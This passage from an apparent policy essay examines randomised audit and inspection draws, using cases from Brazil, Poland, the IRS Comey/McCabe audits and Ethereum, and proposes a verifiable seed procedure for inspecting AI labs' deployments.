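*How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, by Ferrali and Kim, found that the audits helped remove corrupt politicians but did little about corrupt bureaucrats, even though bureaucrats could also face severe penalties. Management practices improved for four years, and only in the most corrupt municipalities. A lab that replaces an executive after a bad inspection might likewise keep the staff who falsified the logs.

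### How much was due to chance?

The effect of random choice is hard to isolate from everything that came with it.

| Part of the system | Best evidence | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning auditors or inspectors at random | Suspicious pairings in Madagascar almost vanished when an outsider ran the draw | IT staff found a way round it within months |
| Raising the risk of a random audit | Less waste and corruption in Brazil's 120 municipalities | The municipalities already expected real audits with real penalties |
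| Paying for accuracy | The jump in reported pollution in Gujarat | The bonus began for all assigned auditors at once |
| Repeating some checks | More accurate reports in Gujarat after a recheck | Rechecked auditors may have differed in other ways |
| Punishing what the audit finds | The 72 percent estimate for Brazil | It depends on a model of how mayors behave |

Audits don't have to be random to deter people. In an Indonesian experiment that Avis and colleagues cite, about 24 percent of the reported spending on village projects was missing, and telling villages that an audit was certain cut this by 8 percentage points. Random selection makes deterrence cheaper because fewer places need to be audited. A typical Brazilian lottery selected 60 municipalities but gave thousands of mayors reason to worry.

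Random selection also weakens favouritism. Estache and colleagues report that in Ecuador, political connections helped firms win contracts awarded at officials' discretion but had no effect on contracts assigned by lottery. A verifiable seed could extend that protection to draws run by an organiser nobody trusts, but it could not replace the pay, rechecks and penalties.

### Poland: who hears a court case?

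Polish courts used to assign cases in order of arrival, with separate sequences for different types of case, according to a government reply published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. A lawyer who knew the sequence could try to time a filing to get a particular judge. In January 2018 the justice ministry introduced a daily computer draw across the country. Radio Kraków's *We wtorek rusza system losowego przydzielania spraw sędziom* reported the ministry's promise that the head of a court division would only print out the result. At first the national system covered only first-instance cases heard by a single judge, while appeals and cases for larger panels were still being piloted.

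The draw doesn't give every judge a chance at every case. Informatyk Zakładowy's *Algorytm losowania utworzony na podstawie dokumentacji analitycznej* (2021) explains that the program first forms a pool of the judges with the lightest workloads, then picks one of them with a hardware random number generator. In a division of twelve judges with a pool of three, anyone who can see the workloads can rule out nine judges before the draw. An official who can alter the workload records could move a judge into or out of the pool without touching the random numbers.

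The ministry publishes a description of the algorithm, most recently in gov.pl's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025), but outsiders can't tell from a description whether the program follows it. To check that, they would need the source code, the random numbers and some assurance that nobody replaced those numbers. Mazur (2025), a deputy justice minister, told parliament in November that the ministry had commissioned a security audit, which included a review of the source code and was due to end on 10 January 2026.

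Brazil's Supreme Court had a similar dispute over the program that assigns its cases. Silva, Simplicio and colleagues (2020), in *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems*, report that the court repeatedly refused to disclose how the program worked. They propose that the prosecutor, the defence and others, such as the bar council, make the seed themselves by commit-reveal. Anyone could then check the result from the signed messages without inspecting the court's computer.

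A government can also weaken a fair draw by exempting cases from it. *Suwerenność narodu vs. liberalna jurystokracja* (2025), a polemic by the conservative Hungarian institute Alapjogokért Központ, accuses Poland's present government of abolishing random allocation and manipulating the panels in criminal cases. The draw continues, so "abolishing" is an overstatement, but verifying a seed can't settle which cases or panel seats should be in the draw.

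In the latest ruling, on 15 October 2026, the EU's Court of Justice considered cases that the system had reassigned at random after the original judge asked to be released from them. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), the court held that the new bench still counts as an independent and impartial tribunal, even if the judge concerned can't appeal against the reassignment. The court also said the system should follow transparent rules that prevent arbitrary use and unauthorised interference.

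Random reassignment alone would not protect an AI inspection. Suppose two of ten eligible auditors are friendly to a lab. A fair draw picks one of them 20 percent of the time. If the lab can persuade up to two unfriendly auditors to withdraw after being drawn, its chance of getting a friendly one rises to 53 percent, even though every draw is fair. The rules should therefore limit the reasons for withdrawing and require someone other than the auditor to confirm them. The inspector should also publish how many auditors withdrew from each case.

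### Citizens as overseers

Labs can affect the careers of auditors and officials. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg argues that citizens chosen by lot can help for this reason, but that they are much better suited to oversight than to lawmaking.

Powerful interests can influence who gets elected or appointed. They can also reward officials later, perhaps with a job in the industry, and they benefit from assumptions that political insiders share. A lab might not even need to mention a future job to an official who already hopes for one. To influence a nurse who serves for two weeks, it would mostly have to use money or threats. Bagg thinks money and threats are easier to police, and points out that courts already protect jurors with anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after trials.

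Lawmaking would destroy much of this advantage. Laws interact and compete for the same money, so citizens would need years of training to judge them on their own. Over those years they could form factions and build political careers. Shorter terms would leave them more dependent on the organisers and experts who brief them, whom lobbyists would then target. Giving each panel a single issue wouldn't help either, because someone would still have to divide up the issues and set priorities among them.

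Bagg instead proposes citizen oversight juries. Jurors would have to attend, as in a criminal trial, and would serve for days or at most weeks. Two opposing sides would present evidence on a narrow question, such as whether officials had favoured a company at the public's expense. The jury could overturn the decision or, in a weaker version, send it for further review. For AI inspections, a jury might decide whether an inspector had a valid reason to cancel a visit that the draw required. Landemore and Tang propose that an assembly set the pace of frontier AI, which is much closer to the open-ended work that Bagg would not give to randomly chosen citizens.

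Letting opposing sides brief the jury reduces the organiser's control over the briefings, but the sides may not be equally strong. An AI lab can afford better lawyers and technical witnesses than a civil-society group, and it may hold most of the evidence. The jury system would need to fund the weaker side and give its experts access to confidential records.

Someone also has to write the jury's question and set its standard of proof. Bagg accepts that legislators might design a jury unfairly, but replies that they could do the same to any oversight body. Bagg worries most that another body with a veto would obstruct reform and protect the status quo. For example, a lab could appeal every unwelcome finding to a jury to gain time. Letting juries review decisions to drop an inspection, but not decisions to carry one out, would limit that tactic.

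### What a blockchain can guarantee and an inspector can't

On a blockchain, software can carry out the result of a draw automatically. A lottery contract pays the winner, and Ethereum's software accepts a block only from the proposer the draw selected. After an inspection draw, however, people still have to travel to the site, look in the right places and report what they find.

| Guarantee | On a blockchain | In an inspection |
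|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change the list or rule unnoticed | The public record fixes both | Carries over if the inspector publishes commitments |
| Anyone can recompute the selection | Yes | Carries over, though sometimes only after the visit |
| Extra identities bring no advantage | Chances depend on the money staked, so splitting it gains nothing | Needs an organisation that checks who and what is on the list |
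| Breaking a rule costs money | A contract can keep a deposit | Needs legal penalties |
| A missed step leaves a trace | Software records it | Carries over only for steps with a public deadline |
| The result takes effect | Automatically | Lost, although a law can order people to act |
| Others can check that the work was valid | Every participant's software checks each block | Mostly lost, although rechecks and exact recomputation recover part of it |

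Putting more of the inspection on a blockchain wouldn't restore the lost guarantees. If a contract returned a lab's deposit once the inspector signed a clean report, the lab could bribe the inspector to sign without inspecting anything, because the contract can check only the signature. Requiring a second signature from a randomly chosen rechecker would force the lab to bribe two people. Silva and colleagues also warn that an outside blockchain adds risks, including software bugs and collusion among the people who run it.

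A lab also has more time to collude than a buyer on Ethereum, who has minutes to reach the right proposer before the block is due. The lab may have weeks between an inspector's visit and the final report, and it can reward the inspector with a job years later. Deadlines can shorten the time before the report, and a ban on working for inspected companies can make the reward harder to give.

The law has some powers that a blockchain lacks. A smart contract can take only the money someone has deposited, while a court can impose a larger fine, send a bribe-taker to prison or order a lab to open its records. Investigators can question witnesses and protect employees who report wrongdoing. Courts can also reopen a case long after the draw, as the appeals court did when it overturned Gary Jackman's conviction because of Hartford's faulty jury list. These powers help only if the courts and investigators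 are independent of the lab.

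## Checking a finished draw

Courts and investigators need evidence about a draw, most of which exists only if somebody saves it at the time. A journalist or rival lab that knows only which sites were selected can't check the draw, and should ask the organiser for seven records.

| Record | How to check it | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| The list, with a timestamped commitment | Hash the list and compare the result with a copy published before the seed | Somebody could have changed the list to suit the seed |
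| The rule, as text and as code | Write a second program from the text and run both on test seeds | The code doesn't follow the rule, through error or design |
| The statement naming the seed source | Confirm that it came first and allows only one value | The organiser could choose among several seeds |
| All commitments and opened values | Recompute each hash and check the deadlines | A contributor switched numbers or opened late |
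| Missing values | Count them, and work out later what each would have done | A contributor may have refused an unwelcome result |
| The output | Rerun the draw | The announced selection did not come from this draw |
| Proof of action | Match every selected entry to a dated inspection report | The inspector skipped or swapped a visit |

Most of these failures show only that somebody had a chance to cheat. A rerun that gives a different result proves the announced result is wrong, but the cause may be innocent, as when the IETF's chair used the wrong list.

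Even a careful statement can prove ambiguous, as happened with share prices, which Eastlake warns against using. An outsider can then run the rule on every plausible reading and see who benefits from the organiser's choice.

### Why results rarely expose a cheat

A lab with a 5 percent chance of selection per draw has to go unselected 59 times in a row before the probability of that happening by chance falls below 5 percent. With quarterly draws, that takes almost 15 years. If the regulator draws one of 20 labs each time, about one honest lab in the group will go that long without being selected. A lab that only halves its chance of selection is even harder to detect, because it would still be selected every ten years on average, instead of every five.

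More data doesn't necessarily help. Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2018), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, studied about 625,000 cases that Brazil's Supreme Court assigned between 2008 and 2017. In 13 of 14 types of case, the judges' chances of receiving a new one differed by more than luck would explain, although most of the differences were too small to matter in practice. The differences could be innocent, because the court sends related cases to the same judge without a draw, and the data didn't show which cases those were. The court also says it adjusts for past caseloads, but doesn't disclose how. Even equal chances would not have ruled out that someone steered one important case.

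### Testing refusals, late changes and restarts

Irregularities in the procedure can reveal cheating much sooner. For each one, an outsider can ask what the draw would have selected without it. If a contributor withheld a number, the outsider adds the number back. If the organiser changed the list late, the outsider reruns the draw on the old list, and if the organiser restarted the draw, the outsider finishes the abandoned one.

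Suppose a lab with a 5 percent chance of selection fails to open its number in six draws and hands over all six numbers afterwards. If the failures were honest, the chance that at least two of those numbers would have led to the lab's selection is 3.3 percent, and the chance that at least three would have is 0.2 percent. If the lab has lost a number, the outsider should count it as one that would have led to the lab's selection. This rule is unfair to a lab whose computer really broke down, so each lab should leave a sealed copy of its number with a third party.

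Only one draw in 20 goes against the lab. A cheat that refuses all of those results could make its refusals look like harmless, random failures only by refusing every other result too.

Looking at what happened after the refusals is much less useful. Nagy and colleagues ran this kind of test on Ethereum and found that Coinbase, a large staking company, missed late slots in 71 epochs and then won 222 slots, against 228 expected. Luck alone would produce at least 222 about two-thirds of the time, so the result shows no sign of manipulation. The test can work for a staker that wants to win more slots, because successful cheating raises the total. A lab avoiding inspection would have no visits after its refusals, but an honest lab with ten failures also has a 60 percent chance of no visits in those ten draws.

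Some cheating leaves very few irregularities to test for. In the simulations of *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, an attacker who captured one chosen slot had to sacrifice only 1.1 slots on average, a loss that is easy to blame on the network. Alpturer and Weinberg's *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) leaves open whether a staker could profit while missing every slot of the epoch equally often.

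The regulator should also choose its tests before it sees the results. If it tests 20 honest labs and flags any result that luck would produce less than 5 percent of the time, it can expect to flag about one of them.

### The tax audits of James Comey and Andrew McCabe

In July 2022 the New York Times reported that the US tax agency, the IRS, had selected two of President Trump's adversaries for a rare and intrusive kind of audit. They were James Comey, the FBI director Trump fired in 2017, and Andrew McCabe, who had been Comey's deputy. The IRS audited Comey's 2017 return and McCabe's 2019 return under its National Research Program, which picks returns at random to measure how well people comply with tax law.

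Mediaite's *Two FBI Directors Fired by Trump Each Faced 1 in 31,000 Chance* repeats the Times's odds of an audit, about 1 in 30,600 for Comey and 1 in 19,250 for McCabe. Multiplying these gives 1 in 589 million. Tax Notes' *Former IRS Officials Skeptical of Foul Play in Comey, McCabe Audits* (2022) reports that a second Times article put the chance of both audits at about 1 in 82 million, so that article must have used different assumptions.

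The IRS divides taxpayers into groups and samples some, including people with high incomes, more heavily. Law & Crime's *IRS Watchdog Clears Ex-Commissioner of Impropriety in 'Random' Audits of Trump Foes* reports that the odds in the most heavily sampled group were 1 in 138 for 2017 and 1 in 202 for 2019. Whether both men were in that group is not public, but if they were, the odds of selecting both were about 1 in 28,000.

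Even that figure applies to a question about these two men and these two years, which people chose only after seeing the result. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, quoted in the University of Wisconsin's *How Unlikely Is It That the Audits of Comey and McCabe Were a Coincidence?*, describes the difficulty as asking how probable something is in an imaginary universe when it has already happened in ours. Educated Guesswork notes that Trump disliked many people, so the draw was much more likely to select some of them than to select Comey and McCabe in particular.

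Suppose newspapers would have found it equally suspicious if the IRS had audited any two of 100 prominent critics over four years. The probability of that happening by chance then depends almost entirely on each critic's odds of being audited.

| Each critic's chance per year | Chance of at least two audits among the 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 7,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 170, roughly the most heavily sampled group | 68% |

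Nobody outside the IRS knows which row is closest, so the coincidence alone could not settle whether somebody had rigged the selection.

### What the inspector general found

The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration investigated and published a report that December, which is quoted at length in *TIGTA Report*, an article in the accountants' publication The Trusted Professional. For both years, the IRS had first drawn a sample of more than 10,900 returns. A contractor who had not worked on those draws reran them week by week from the recorded seeds and got the same returns. The inspector general also found no malicious code that would force the selection of a particular person, and concluded that the original selections were random.

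But the IRS then lacked the staff for so many audits and cut each sample to 4,000. It drew these smaller samples with new seeds that it had not written down beforehand, so somebody could have privately tried seeds until one kept a particular taxpayer in the sample. If the cut treated all returns alike, each had about a 37 percent chance of staying in, so keeping Comey would have taken fewer than three tries on average, as would keeping McCabe two years later. The inspector general found no misconduct but referred the matter to its investigators.

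This gap can explain only a small part of the coincidence. Both men had to be in the original samples, and rigging the cut could have raised each man's overall chance by a factor of at most 2.7. That would raise the chance of selecting both from 1 in 82 million to about 1 in 11 million. Heavier sampling of high incomes and choosing the question after the fact could account for far more.

The Hill's *Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits* quotes Eric Toder, a former head of IRS research, who was "99.99 percent sure" there was no foul play but said nobody could definitively rule it out. Federal Times' *Tax audits of Comey, McCabe were random, inspector general says* (2022) left out the problem with the second draw, so its headline is more definite than the evidence supports.

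The inspector general also found a programming error dating from 2010. For most returns, the program jumped back to an earlier place in its file of random numbers instead of using the next number, so the samples were not quite the ones the written plan would have produced. Rerunning the same program would repeat the error and match the original samples perfectly, which is why an outsider should write a second program from the text of the rule.

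### What a verifiable draw would have settled

Mark Mazur, another former head of IRS research, told Tax Notes that the IRS had designed the selection so that government auditors could repeat it. The public had no way to do so. A rerun can confirm that the seeds produce the recorded sample, but it can't show how somebody chose them.

With a public draw, the IRS would have published a masked list and taken its seed from a source outside its control. Because it sampled returns as they arrived, it would have needed a new commitment and a new seed each week. Comey and McCabe could have used VRF proofs to confirm that the draw picked their own entries. The cut to 4,000 would not have needed another seed if the original draw had ranked the returns within each income group, because the IRS could have kept the top of each ranking.

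That would have ruled out a rigged seed without a five-month investigation. It would not have shown whether the income groups were fair, whether the IRS had left a friend of the president off the list, or whether the auditors treated the two men more harshly than others.

### A specimen draw

Suppose a fictional regulator, the Model Inspection Office, wants to examine the logs of four of 40 deployments in the first quarter of 2027. Lab A runs deployments 1 to 12, B runs 13 to 22, C runs 23 to 30, D runs 31 to 36 and E runs 37 to 40.

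| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The Office publishes a draft list, the rule and its code, test results, the seed source and the fallback |
| Friday 12 March | Complaints about the list close |
| Monday 15 March | The Office freezes all of this as a statement, *S*. It picks a random 256-bit number, *K*, leaves a sealed copy with a court registry, and prints the hashes of *S* and *K* in two national newspapers |
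| Thursday 1 April | For each deployment, the lab publishes a Merkle root of the quarter's logs and the number of records |
| Friday 2 April, morning | The newspapers print a hash of all 40 roots |
| Friday 2 April, noon UTC | drand publishes the round named in *S*; its value is *R* |
| Friday 2 April, 12:10 | The Office opens *K* |
| Friday 9 April | Complaints about the calculation close |
| Friday 28 May | The Office publishes a dated report on each selected deployment |
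| Monday 31 May | A new drand round selects a fifth of the examined records for a second team to recheck |

The seed is

*Z* = Hash(*S* ‖ *R* ‖ *K*).

The rule hashes *Z* together with each deployment's number and selects the four deployments with the lowest hashes. Suppose these are deployments 27, 9, 33 and 14. An outsider can compare *S* and *K* with the newspapers of 15 March, check drand's signature on *R*, and run the code to get the same four numbers.

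The draw selected none of Lab E's deployments, but this is little reason for suspicion because the lab has only four. A fair draw would miss Lab E 64 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Lab A, which has twelve deployments.

If deployment 9 turns out to have closed before January, the Office publishes the reason and selects the deployment with the fifth-lowest hash instead. If Lab A can't produce the logs, deployment 9 fails its inspection and the Office doesn't replace it.

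If drand is late, the Office waits and keeps *K* sealed. If the round is still missing at noon on Friday 16 April, *R* becomes that evening's EuroMillions numbers followed by Saturday's US Powerball numbers, written in the IETF's format. The switch happens before either lottery is drawn, so nobody can make it to get a result they prefer. If the Office doesn't open *K*, the court registry does. If neither does, outside auditors examine all 40 deployments, so nobody can avoid an audit by withholding *K*.

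The smallest coalitions below assume that drand still has 20 operators and needs 11 of them to sign, as it did in March 2025.

| Aim | Smallest coalition | Trace in the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Bias the seed secretly | The Office and 11 drand operators, who compute *R* before 15 March and try different values of *K* | None |
| Replace an unwelcome seed with the fallback | 10 operators and one person who knows *K* | A drand round missing for two weeks |
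| Predict the selection | 11 operators and one person who knows *K* | None |
| Block the seed for two weeks | 10 operators | The missing round |
| Block the draw entirely | The Office and the court registry | *K* stays sealed, and auditors examine all 40 deployments |

Ten operators are enough to replace the seed because the honest operators' partial signatures let the ten see *R* first. If they wanted to protect a deployment, the second draw would cut its chance of inspection from 10 percent to 1 percent. Predicting the draw would help a lab between 15 March and 1 April, when it could still move forbidden work to a deployment that won't be selected.

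Cheating elsewhere in the draw still takes fewer people than rigging the seed. The Office therefore needs customers, suppliers and the labs' own staff to look for an unlisted forty-first deployment before 12 March, and the second team must not report to the first team's managers.
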